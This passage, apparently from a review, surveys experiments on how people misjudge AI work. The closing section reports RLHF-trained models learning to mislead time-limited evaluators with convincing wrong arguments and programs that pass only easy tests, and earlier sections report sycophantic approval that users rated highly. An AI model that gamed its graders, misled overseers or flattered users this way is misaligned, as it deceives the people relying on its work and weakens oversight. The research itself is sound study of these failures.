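The slowdown depended on the setting. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex task like those they might meet at work, and found that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. A developer who claimed a 20% saving would have been right at Google but badly wrong in METR's trial. Becker and colleagues found evidence that their developers' familiarity with the code and the size of the projects contributed to the slowdown,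 and they expected better results on small new projects or with better AI.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many programmers had moved on to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole job on their own. In its February update, METR (2026) reported that 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, had worked on more than 800 jobs. The pay fell from $150 an hour to $50. AI now cut the time by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more).

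METR doesn't trust these figures, because the developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some jobs out of the trial to avoid having to do them without AI. One described avoiding jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. AI saves the most time on jobs like these, so the trial probably understates the saving. Another problem was that one developer didn't finish any of the jobs randomly assigned to be done without AI. The recorded times had also become less reliable, since someone who works on something else while an agent runs can't easily say how long the original job took.

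In a progress report from the same month, METR (2026) concluded that recent models probably do speed developers up materially, but that this trial design no longer measures the speedup reliably. The finding that developers felt faster but were measurably slower therefore applies to the tools of early 2025 and can't be assumed to hold for those of 2026.

Whether developers still overestimate the saving is unclear, because METR's account of the second trial includes no average self-estimate to compare with the measured times. If the returning developers had repeated their earlier estimate of 20%, they would have been within two points of the new measurement, but only by luck, since they gave that estimate when AI had actually increased their times by 19%. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, whereas an 18% saving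 makes a developer only about 1.2 times as fast. Nobody has timed the work behind the threefold claim, and respondents may have been thinking of the sort of job that developers kept out of the trial, so the two figures don't refute each other.

METR is considering several fixes. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay, which should persuade more developers to accept random assignment. It could give everyone the same task, which would stop people from withholding tasks but would lose the realism of the original design. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but then more of the developers who strongly dislike working without AI would decline to take part.

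### Confidence

Real people have made the same misjudgement as the programmer who gave five stars to an insecure lookup function. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) analysed the work of 47 people on five security-related programming tasks. They randomly assigned 33 people to use an assistant built on Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and the other 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web. One task was to write a function that adds a person's name and age to a database table, which can be vulnerable to the same attack as the customer lookup. Two raters classified each solution as secure, partially secure or insecure, using definitions based on the participants' mistakes.

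On four of the five tasks, the people with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often than the people without it. They were also more likely to believe that their code was secure. A company that compared the two groups by how secure they thought their code was would have preferred the group with the less secure code.

The experiment can't be used to estimate how secure AI-assisted code is today, because two thirds of the participants were undergraduates, the group without AI was small, and Codex is several generations old. It does show that confidence and quality can move in opposite directions when running the code doesn't expose the fault. For example, an insecure function can still add names to a table correctly.

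Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied how well people can tell whether each answer from a model is right. Across two sets of experiments, 301 participants read a model's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions, with its explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o. The researchers read the probability that the model assigned to its answer directly from the model, and didn't show it to the participants.

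Participants overestimated the models' accuracy, perhaps partly because of how the questions were chosen. The researchers picked questions that spread the model's confidence fairly evenly from low to high, and the resulting sets were hard. GPT-3.5 got 55% right, PaLM2 50% and GPT-4o 63%. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would overestimate its accuracy on such a set whatever the explanations were like.

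Longer explanations also made participants more confident, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. The choice of questions can't explain this finding. The extra confidence is part of P, the AI's persuasiveness, and scoring a model by its users' confidence would reward long explanations.

Steyvers and colleagues measured two gaps. A *calibration gap* exists when people's confidence matches the model's accuracy less well than the model's own confidence does. A *discrimination gap* exists when people's confidence separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones less well than the model's own confidence does. If six out of ten answers are right and a participant gives each one a 60% chance of being right, her average confidence matches the model's accuracy, but her ratings don't identify the four wrong answers. A company that used her confidence as a score would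 get a fair estimate of the assistant's overall accuracy but couldn't use it to find the sessions that went badly.

Both gaps narrowed when the researchers matched the wording of the explanations to the model's internal confidence, so that an explanation began with an expression of doubt when the model had assigned its answer a low probability. The models therefore had useful information about their own errors that the default explanations left out, and participants used it when it was included. A teammate's confidence can be a decent measure if the assistant conveys its uncertainty accurately, but it would be unwise to rely on that when the assistant's training rewards it for making users confident.

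Most of the participants also had little way of checking the answers, which matters because people with nothing else to go on judge the explanation. Steyvers and colleagues expected their participants to lack expertise in the multiple-choice subjects, on which earlier research had found that non-experts score close to chance. Experts have more to go on, but Perry and colleagues' participants could all read code and were overconfident too.

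A very small pilot had a similar result. In *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality*, Cho, Do and colleagues (2025) asked five people with engineering backgrounds to check whether software had correctly aligned X-ray images with a 3D scan, as a surgeon would need before drilling. Participants trusted the AI more and found it more helpful when it explained its verdicts, but their accuracy was 68% with the explanations and 71% without. Five people judging a dozen cases in each condition is too small a sample to interpret that difference, so the pilot shows only that trust rose without any visible gain in accuracy.

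### Acceptance

For acceptance, the gap follows partly from arithmetic. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by watching clips of blood vessels in the brains of mice and deciding whether the blood is flowing or has stalled. The players judged 40 clips alone, then 40 with an AI's recommendations, seeing the correct answer after each decision, and finally 40 with the recommendations but without the answers. The researchers simulated the AI so that exactly 30 of every 40 recommendations were right.

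Let A be the share of clips on which a player agrees with the AI, and *d* the share on which the AI is wrong and the player overrules it. The AI is wrong on a quarter of the clips, so the player wrongly agrees on 0.25 − *d* of them and rightly agrees on A − (0.25 − *d*). Because there are only two possible answers, overruling a wrong recommendation always gives the right one. Adding the right answers together gives

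$$\text{accuracy} = A - 0.25 + 2d$$

A perfect player overrules every wrong recommendation and no right ones, which gives an A of 0.75, a *d* of 0.25 and an accuracy of 100%. A player who accepts every recommendation has an A of 1, a *d* of 0 and an accuracy of 75%, the same as the AI alone. But an acceptance rate of 75% is not a safe target, because a player who accepted every wrong recommendation and rejected a third of the right ones would also reach it, and would be correct only half the time.

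The real players came close to this pattern. Inkpen and colleagues sorted them into three groups by how well they did alone. The table gives their results in the final round. The share of wrong recommendations they accepted is calculated from the published percentages.

| Players | Accuracy alone | Recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
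| 16 weakest | 51% | 74% | 64% | 67% |
| 33 in the middle | 68% | 67% | 40% | 74% |
| 9 strongest | 88% | 73% | 20% | 88% |

The weakest and strongest players accepted almost the same share of recommendations, but their accuracy differed by 21 points.

If a company redesigned the interface so that everyone accepted all of the AI's suggestions, all three groups would score 75%. The weakest players would gain eight points, the middle group would barely change, and the strongest would lose 13. Whether a rise in acceptance helps or hurts a player therefore depends on whether the player is less or more accurate than the AI.

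Acceptance was also a poor way to choose between assistants in this experiment. The three versions of the AI were all correct 75% of the time but made different errors. One made as many mistakes on stalled vessels as on flowing ones, one often missed stalls, and one often raised false alarms about flowing vessels. Players accepted 69%, 73% and 68% of these versions' recommendations, respectively, and their accuracy was 72%, 72% and 77%. The version with the lowest acceptance rate had the most accurate players. Neither the differences in overall acceptance nor those in accuracy were statistically significant, so the ranking might not hold up in a larger study.

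The reason behind it is better supported. Players were already good at recognising flowing vessels, so they could catch false alarms. They accepted significantly fewer errors from the version that raised false alarms than from the version that missed stalls. Each error that a player catches lowers the acceptance rate and improves the result, so a vendor that chose assistants by acceptance rate would tend to favour one whose mistakes are hard to spot.

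Perry and colleagues cite an earlier study of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. Programmers' sense of their own productivity correlated with how many suggestions they accepted, but not with how long a round of coding took.

Acceptance isn't always misleading, though. In METR's first trial, the developers' behaviour hinted at a problem that their estimates of time saved had missed. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues took this as evidence that the AI was unreliable on these projects and that its unreliability contributed to the slowdown.

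### Ratings, and when they follow the result

Ratings might work better when people can see how well the team did. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña et al., 2025) tested this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players build stacks of cards in order without seeing their own cards, and they can share information only through a limited set of hints. The team's score runs from 0 to 25. An AI player can't flatter people or explain itself, which removes the main reasons to distrust ratings of chatbots.

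In the experiment, 241 people each played four games with one AI partner and four with another, without knowing what either was. They earned a dollar for each point of their average score. Afterwards they rated each partner on statements about teamwork, trust, predictability and mutual understanding, and the researchers added up their answers to get a single teamwork rating from 0 to 35.

Some of the best-rated partners were also among the strongest players. They were trained by off-belief learning, a method meant to keep an AI from relying on private signalling conventions. One of them averaged 24.2 points out of 25 when it played with a copy of itself, the best result of the eight agents that people played with. But that score comes from games without people, and two agents that did best with unfamiliar AI partners received low ratings.

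Across all the agents, the score that a person and an AI achieved together correlated with the person's rating at 0.35, so it accounted for about 12% of the variation in ratings. Excluding one agent that chose its moves at random lowered the correlation to 0.20, or 4% of the variation. Each additional point in the game was then associated with a rating only a fifth of a point higher on the 35-point scale.

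That is a weak link for a game with a visible score. Chance explains some of the weakness, because each rating came from one person after a few games, and the score depended on the deal and the person's own play as well as on the AI. Averaging over many players would probably rank the agents more reliably. The choice of questions also contributed. Some asked about things the player is best placed to judge, such as whether a partner was predictable, and a player may reasonably prefer a predictable partner to one that scores two more points.

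Particular blunders had a clearer effect. Players had a button for marking a partner's move as questionable. Of the clicks that followed the AI playing a card, 43% were for cards that the AI could already have identified as unplayable from the information it had, although such moves were rare when the agents played each other. Agents also received lower ratings if they more often discarded cards that their information showed were playable. Excluding the random player, Siu and colleagues estimated a drop of nine rating points for each percentage point of such discards. The remaining agents made this mistake in at most about half a percent of cases, so the whole observed range corresponds to a drop of four or five points. People evidently noticed errors that they could see immediately and attribute to their partner.

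The Stall Catchers experiment gives some discouraging evidence on whether immediate feedback makes ratings more accurate. After a round in which they saw the correct answer following each clip, players rated the AI's performance at 2.45 out of 5 and their own at 3.19. After the next round, without the answers, they rated the AI at 3.32 and themselves at 3.06. The AI was right 75% of the time in both rounds, but its rating rose by almost a full point when its mistakes became harder to see.

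However, the lower rating was no fairer than the higher one. In the round with answers, the players rated the AI well below themselves, although their own decisions, made with its help, were also right 75% of the time. Inkpen and colleagues describe earlier research in which people turned against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when they knew it outperformed human forecasters. Everyone played the rounds in the same order, so the players may also have warmed to the AI because they had used it for longer.

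Players whose accuracy had improved with the AI found it more helpful, and were more satisfied with it, than those whose accuracy had fallen. A company could therefore have learned something about who benefited by comparing the two groups' ratings. But the players may not have noticed their own improvement. Those who already thought the AI was better than they were may have followed it more often and improved as a result. Most players couldn't say what errors the AI made. Whichever version they had worked with, most thought it erred equally on stalled and flowing vessels.

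People can also mark an AI teammate down for reasons that the team's score doesn't explain. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) had 30 people play Overcooked, a game in which cooks share a kitchen and earn a joint score for finished dishes. Twenty of them played in pairs with an AI as the third cook. In one kitchen layout, a new training method for the AI raised these teams' average score to 479, from 435 and 423 with two older methods. The participants still trusted machine teammates less than human ones. All three cooks shared one score, so it can't explain the difference in trust, which may reflect how much each cook seemed to contribute.

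A visible result therefore helps the teammate judge the AI only if he can see how the AI affected it. A Hanabi player who sees a partner throw away a good card knows whose fault it was, but the final score depends on the partner's play, his own play and luck. A programmer whose code has a security hole sees nothing wrong. The developers in METR's trial saw every job finish and knew how long it had taken, but they never saw the same job done both with and without AI.

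A developer could measure how AI affects his speed by tossing a coin before each job for a few months, using AI only on heads, and comparing the average times with and without it. This would give him something close to METR's measurement instead of his own opinion. However, the second trial suggests that he would soon start putting off the jobs he had to do without AI.

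## Experiments on how AI changes the person who judges

Before they started, the developers in METR's first trial already expected AI to save them time, so their overestimate doesn't show how working with it affected their judgement. Other experiments tested this more directly by varying the content or style of an AI's output and comparing people's judgements.

The assistant could affect the programmer's verdict on the insecure lookup function in three ways. He might wrongly think the function is secure because the assistant described it confidently. His standard might change, so that he knows the function doesn't check its inputs but no longer thinks this matters. Or he might misjudge his own contribution, for instance by remembering the assistant's design as his own. These problems need different remedies, because testing the code can correct a mistake about the code but can't restore his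 old standard.

### Confident wording

Researchers have known since the early chatbots that a confident tone affects fact-checking. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They instructed the models to sound authoritative and persuasive in some cases, and cautious and uncertain in others. Crowdworkers who didn't know about these instructions then marked the errors in each answer. The instructions might also have changed how many errors the models made, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

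The crowdworkers undercounted factual errors overall, missing more in the assertive answers and fewer in the cautious ones. By the researchers' count, the cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary answers, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers thought the cautious answers contained more errors than the ordinary ones, so a company that used their counts to choose between the two styles would have picked the less accurate one.

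The researchers' own count is an imperfect benchmark because they knew what they were looking for, and they acknowledge that it isn't strictly unbiased. They also varied the complexity of the language, but this didn't change the crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors, so the effect isn't a general tendency to trust anything that sounds expert.

People asked to rate accuracy, relevance and so on separately don't necessarily judge each one independently. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different task. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, although their instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first and let it influence the individual ratings, in which case the separate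 ratings may mostly measure that impression.

### Flattery

An assistant can also get a better rating by approving of the person rating it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with advice about personal conflicts. They took four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. This was the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the update that OpenAI withdrew for being too sycophantic.

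In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined they were the person asking. Some read the approving reply, and others read a version GPT-4o had rewritten in the same style to agree with the forum. In a third experiment, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had a hidden instruction to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025 preprint).

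The table gives the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Participant's answer | Imagined conflict, tone also varied | Imagined conflict, stated source also varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good the response was | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| How likely they were to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| How right they had been | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
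| How willing they were to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also trusted the approving adviser's competence and integrity more. The effect on their intentions also appeared in their messages to the other person in the dispute, where 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approving ones.

The experiments with imagined conflicts are the stronger evidence against ratings, because the forum's verdict is an independent measure of the advice. Participants rated the reply that contradicted the verdict higher. A Reddit forum can misjudge a family quarrel, but Cheng and colleagues found similar results on how often models side with users when they used crowdworkers' judgements as the baseline instead.

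The live chats are more realistic, but nobody independently judged who was at fault in them. The researchers asked participants for conflicts that resembled deliberately ambiguous examples, and they instructed the disapproving model to disapprove whatever the participant said. A participant who had behaved well would have been right to rate that model lower. The chats therefore show that approval raises ratings, but not that participants gave higher ratings to worse advice.

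All three experiments also lacked a neutral condition. When the researchers tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. Some of the gap in ratings may therefore come from participants marking down critical replies instead of marking up flattering ones. A company choosing between a blunt assistant and an agreeable one would see the same gap either way.

An AI's tone affected people less than the content of its replies. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues made half of the replies warm and informal and the other half machine-like. Tone did not significantly change how right participants thought they had been or whether they wanted to make amends. *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, an experiment on attitudes to ranked-choice voting, varied both the slant of the information and the tone of the message. Slanted information had a strong effect, and a highly sycophantic tone had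 a smaller, separate effect. Telling an assistant to stop complimenting people would therefore solve only part of the problem if it still told them they were right.

### Changed standards

A human teammate who writes with an AI may come to share the opinions in its text, and will then approve of its work partly because they agree with it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote without help. The others had a writing assistant, built on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden prompts steered its suggestions in favour of social media for one group and against it for the other.

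The assistant roughly doubled the odds that a participant's sentence argued for the assistant's side. Laziness explains only part of this effect, because participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words and took only 11.5% of their sentences entirely from the suggestions. Those who spent four to six minutes on the task also leaned towards the assistant's opinion, though less than those who rushed.

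In a survey after the writing task, 45% of the people with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The two assistants moved people's stated attitudes by about 0.2 standard deviations and the opinions in their posts by about 0.5. So some of the change in what people wrote carried over within minutes into what they said they believed, but most of it didn't.

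*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and others, reports two later experiments, with 2,582 participants, in which people's attitudes on other topics also moved towards the assistant's. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text, Scientific American reported, so a log of accepted suggestions would not have shown the influence on them.

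Opinions about social media have no correct answers, so these experiments can't show whether the AI made people's judgement worse. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, used tasks with correct answers. In one, participants saw twelve faces for half a second and said whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets of faces were more sad. Participants answered alone, then saw the answer of an AI biased towards "sad", and could then change their own.

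The researchers were mainly interested in the first answer participants gave for each set, before they saw the AI's answer. Participants called 49.9% of the sets sad before they began working with the AI, 50.7% in the first block of trials with it, and 61.4% in the last. They couldn't have been copying answers they hadn't seen, so they had learned to see faces more as the AI did.

The same kind of learning can also improve judgement. In another task, 120 people estimated what share of moving dots was heading to the right. The average error in their own first estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points after they worked with an accurate algorithm. An algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high raised their estimates by about two points. A teammate whose standards have moved towards the AI's may therefore have become a better judge or a worse one, and his ratings alone won't show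 which.

### Contaminated labels

AI can also influence the people whose labels serve as an answer key. Researchers who study interviews or online posts often pay several people to label each passage by theme, and use the majority's labels to measure a model's accuracy. A tempting alternative is to have a model propose the labels and people only review them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how this affects the key.

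An invented example shows the mechanism. Suppose that there are 100 passages, that people working alone find a certain theme in 20 of them, and that a model also finds it in 20, but only eight passages are on both lists. A common measure of accuracy, the F1 score, counts the overlap against the total number of choices:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{passages on both lists}}{\text{passages on the model's list} + \text{passages on the people's list}}$$

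With a key made by people working alone, the model scores 16/40, or 0.40.

Now suppose the people see the model's list before they decide. They keep their own 20 passages and also accept ten of the twelve that only the model had chosen, because these look plausible enough. The people's list now has 30 passages, 18 of which are also on the model's list, so the score is 36/50, or 0.72. The model's answers are the same as before, but the people's list, which serves as the answer key, now includes ten more of them.

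Schroeder and colleagues found a change of about this size. They mainly used 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19, with 20 possible themes. Five crowdworkers labelled each excerpt, and the answer key included a theme if at least three of them chose it. GPT-4's labels had an average F1 score of 0.47 against a key from people who worked alone, and the same labels scored 0.79 against a key from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same test with its own suggestions.

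Agreement among annotators, the usual check on a key's quality, would have been misleading here. All five annotators agreed with GPT-4's suggestions 8% of the time when they hadn't seen them, and 38% of the time when the form had already highlighted them. Like the persuadable raters in the J model, the annotators agreed more because the same thing had influenced them all.

The suggestions may have improved some labels. The themes were hard to apply, and people working alone often disagreed, so the unaided key isn't fully reliable either. Scoring GPT-4 against the key that people made with Llama's help could test this. If suggestions make annotators more careful or better informed, GPT-4 should score higher against that key than against the unaided one. If its score rises only against the key made with its own suggestions, the annotators are mostly following whichever model they saw.

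Contaminated labels can also change a study's conclusions. People working alone found "basing decisions on data" as a reason for getting vaccinated in four excerpts, which made it the rarest of the motives that people gave as their own. With GPT-4's suggestions, they found it in 19, which tied it for second most common. A health department could plan quite different campaigns depending on which count it used.

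Training another model on the labels may amplify a small bias in them. The biased AI in Glickman and Sharot's face experiment was an image classifier trained on the answers of 50 people who had called 53% of the sets sad, and it called 65% sad. When the researchers trained it on correct labels tilted three points toward sad, its bias stayed at three points, but when they tilted random labels by the same amount, it called every set sad. Noise in the labels makes a bias more influential, and labels for subjective themes are noisy. Large language models may not amplify the bias as much as this small classifier did.

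### The teammate's view of their own part

The evidence on how people see their own contribution is less direct, because these researchers asked participants about the AI's influence and their own competence, not about who deserved credit for the work.

In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, about a third of the people whose assistant's output matched their views thought that it had changed or inspired their argument, compared with about a fifth of those whose assistant's output opposed their views. In the dots task, people said that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one. The influence was equal by Glickman and Sharot's measures, so people apparently noticed it less when it didn't help them.

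In Schroeder and colleagues' main experiment, annotators given suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of both the task and the community they were reading about. The share who failed the built-in comprehension questions didn't change significantly. However, these questions were chosen to be easy, and nearly everyone had agreed on the answers in an earlier test, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

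When people misjudge their own contribution, the mistake can make the AI look better or worse. A programmer who forgets that the assistant suggested the design will think he could have managed without it, and may underreport the time it saved. But he will also vouch for the design as his own independent judgement, and a manager who sees that he and the assistant agree will wrongly count two opinions instead of one.

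### Warnings

Telling people that they were dealing with an AI had little effect in these experiments. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it was an AI trusted the source less and rated the reply 0.64 points lower, but its approval affected their view of the conflict just as much. Annotators found suggestions from an AI about equally helpful whether or not they knew the source.

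Warnings about bias have had mixed results. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the paper on the death penalty and similar topics, reports that warning people before they wrote didn't reduce the shift in attitudes, and neither did telling them afterwards. In a medical task, however, Vicente and Matute (2026) found in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* that participants followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions and picked up less of its bias when told how often it was wrong instead of how often it was right.

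Differences between the two tasks might explain this. A stated error rate gives people a reason to check each recommendation, and a medical case can have a right answer to check it against. Someone writing about the death penalty with a slanted assistant has no right answer to check against, and most participants in those experiments didn't notice the slant.

A warning that makes people resist an AI's persuasion may also stop them from learning something true. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested whether conversations with ChatGPT could talk people out of misconceptions, and found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. A good warning would make people resist the AI more when it is wrong than when it is right, so researchers need to measure resistance in both cases.

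Training might help too. Hosking and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that precise instructions, several examples and a trained group of annotators would partly protect error ratings from first impressions. General experience with AI seems to offer little protection, since Cheng and colleagues' results held regardless of people's familiarity with it. Knowledge of the subject may help more. In the experiment on ranked-choice voting, people who had already come across the system were less affected.

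### What a later review could undo

Suppose the programmer returns to the lookup function a month later, without the assistant. If he had only misjudged the code, he can correct the mistake by testing it. Rereading may not be enough, especially for written work, where the confident wording is part of the text. In Hosking and colleagues' study, the confident tone misled crowdworkers who had never worked with the models whose answers they read.

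If the human teammate's standard has changed, he will apply the new one when he later reviews his own work. Glickman and Sharot's participants gave a first answer without help on every trial, and these first answers still drifted. He also can't reliably report what his old standard was. After the writing task, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they had believed before it, and even these answers had shifted towards the assistant's opinion by 14% of a standard deviation. Restoring the old standard requires either criteria he wrote down before he began or a reviewer who hasn't worked with the assistant.

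The change might wear off within the month. Cheng, Jakesch, Schroeder and their colleagues each measured their effects in the same session that produced them. The sessions lasted about six minutes for the social media posts and about 35 for the labels. A programmer may use the same assistant every working day, so his standards could drift further than the participants' did, or he could catch enough of its mistakes to stop trusting it.

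A contaminated answer key is easier to repair, because new annotators can label a sample of the passages without seeing the model's suggestions. Asking the original annotators to relabel the sample would be cheaper, but it would correct only the labels they had accepted carelessly. If the suggestions had changed how they understood a theme to match the model's labels, they would choose the same labels again.

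The programmer couldn't tell from the finished code how much of it was his own work. The session log could show which lines he accepted and which he typed, but not which of his ideas came from suggestions he rejected. To find out what he can do without the assistant, he would have to write a similar function alone.

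## Training experiments that optimise human approval

The J model predicts that training an AI on people's verdicts will improve the verdicts more than the work. Researchers have tested this by training language models to win approval and measuring the quality of the output separately.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The *oracle reward* depends on whether an output is correct, so it measures V. The *human reward* depends on whether a person working under a time limit thinks the output is correct. The *training reward* is an automatic imitation of human judgement, which developers use because paying people to judge every output during training would cost too much. Developers optimise the training reward and often check their progress with the human reward. If the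 same tricks make wrong outputs score well with both people and the imitation, both of these rewards can rise while the oracle reward does not change.

One task was to answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Several readers with no time limit produced the answer key. The other task was to write a short Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

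For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two training rewards. The task-specific one imitated people who had judged similar arguments, and the general one imitated users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies and pick the better one. There were too few human judgements of programs to imitate, so the researchers ran a pilot study of how people check programs. Because participants mostly wrote two or three simple tests, the training reward for programming was whether a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This crude reward correlated with the evaluators' later verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

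Both models were small even by 2024 standards, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). The researchers hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. Both groups judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct verdicts. The readers had the passage and three minutes for each answer. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests.

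Training barely changed correctness under any of the rewards, but it did change the evaluators' verdicts. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators called right, counted only on problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
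| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The first two rows are enough to work out roughly which outputs gained approval. Each additional wrong output that evaluators approve adds one to both approvals and errors, while each additional right one adds one to approvals and removes one error. If the share of correct outputs stayed the same, the rise in wrong outputs approved is half the sum of the two changes. For programming, this is

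$$\frac{14.3 + 14.4}{2} \approx 14$$

For every 100 programs, evaluators approved about 14 more wrong ones after training and no more correct ones. With the task-specific reward, they approved about 11 more wrong answers per 100 and about five fewer correct ones. The general reward did slightly better: evaluators approved about eight more wrong answers and one more correct one.

Training made the outputs harder to judge, rather than making the evaluators careless. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, or made up evidence that had little to do with its answer. After training, it argued consistently for one answer and its invented evidence was more plausible. Its programs had become less readable, so the students relied more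 on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one case, the original model's program passed 58% of the full set of tests but failed the first one the evaluator tried. The trained model's program passed only 27% of the full set, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

This is extremal Goodhart, because passing a few simple tests is a fair sign of quality only among programs written to solve the whole problem. It is also a cobra effect, because rewarding easy tests produced programs that pass them and little else. The arguments on the question-answering task are a cobra effect too, but there the training rewarded persuasion instead of passing easy tests.

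Ratings are noisy, but the noise can't explain the results on question answering. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbots, identical content received ratings across the whole scale. A reward model that learns from such data will have random errors, and training will favour answers that those errors overrate, which is regressional Goodhart. But the people who judged the trained model made their own random errors, so an argument that only benefited from errors in the earlier ratings wouldn't have impressed them. The training must have found something that works on people more generally.

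Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the oracle reward and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the problems. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On question answering, this training improved the choice of answer but not the argument for it, so evaluators often said they were unsure. A company that chose between the two kinds of training by the gain in approval would have rejected the one that improved correctness.

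These evaluators only read what the model had produced, so none of them was a teammate. External graders who read an AI's argument in a hurry face the same risk, and hiding which model wrote it doesn't help if the argument itself misleads them. More time probably would help, since readers without a time limit had produced the answer key. The experiment didn't test how much time evaluators need, or whether more expert evaluators would do better.

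### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) have since cast doubt on the question-answering result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They inspected the code and found that the reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the passage. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it. The model in training received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether these shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the question, and it classified 88.6% of the training examples as insufficient.

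In the J model, this amounts to a score without V. Better answers couldn't raise the reward, and the model could rarely have found them anyway, so training could improve little except persuasion. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in ordinary training, where a developer would try hard to avoid such gaps.

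They then reran the training with the general reward. With the original setup, the reward again rose while accuracy slipped. The trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, as one might expect from a model that couldn't work out the answer. Next they gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, which required a newer model that can read longer texts, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They also had the model reason before answering, and marked for the reward model which quotations came from the passage. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose too.

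It isn't clear how much each change contributed. When Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but went back to the missing and shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the passages account for most of the improvement. But accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, which suggests the original pattern depends on details of the model or the instructions. They didn't have enough computing power to test the two separately.

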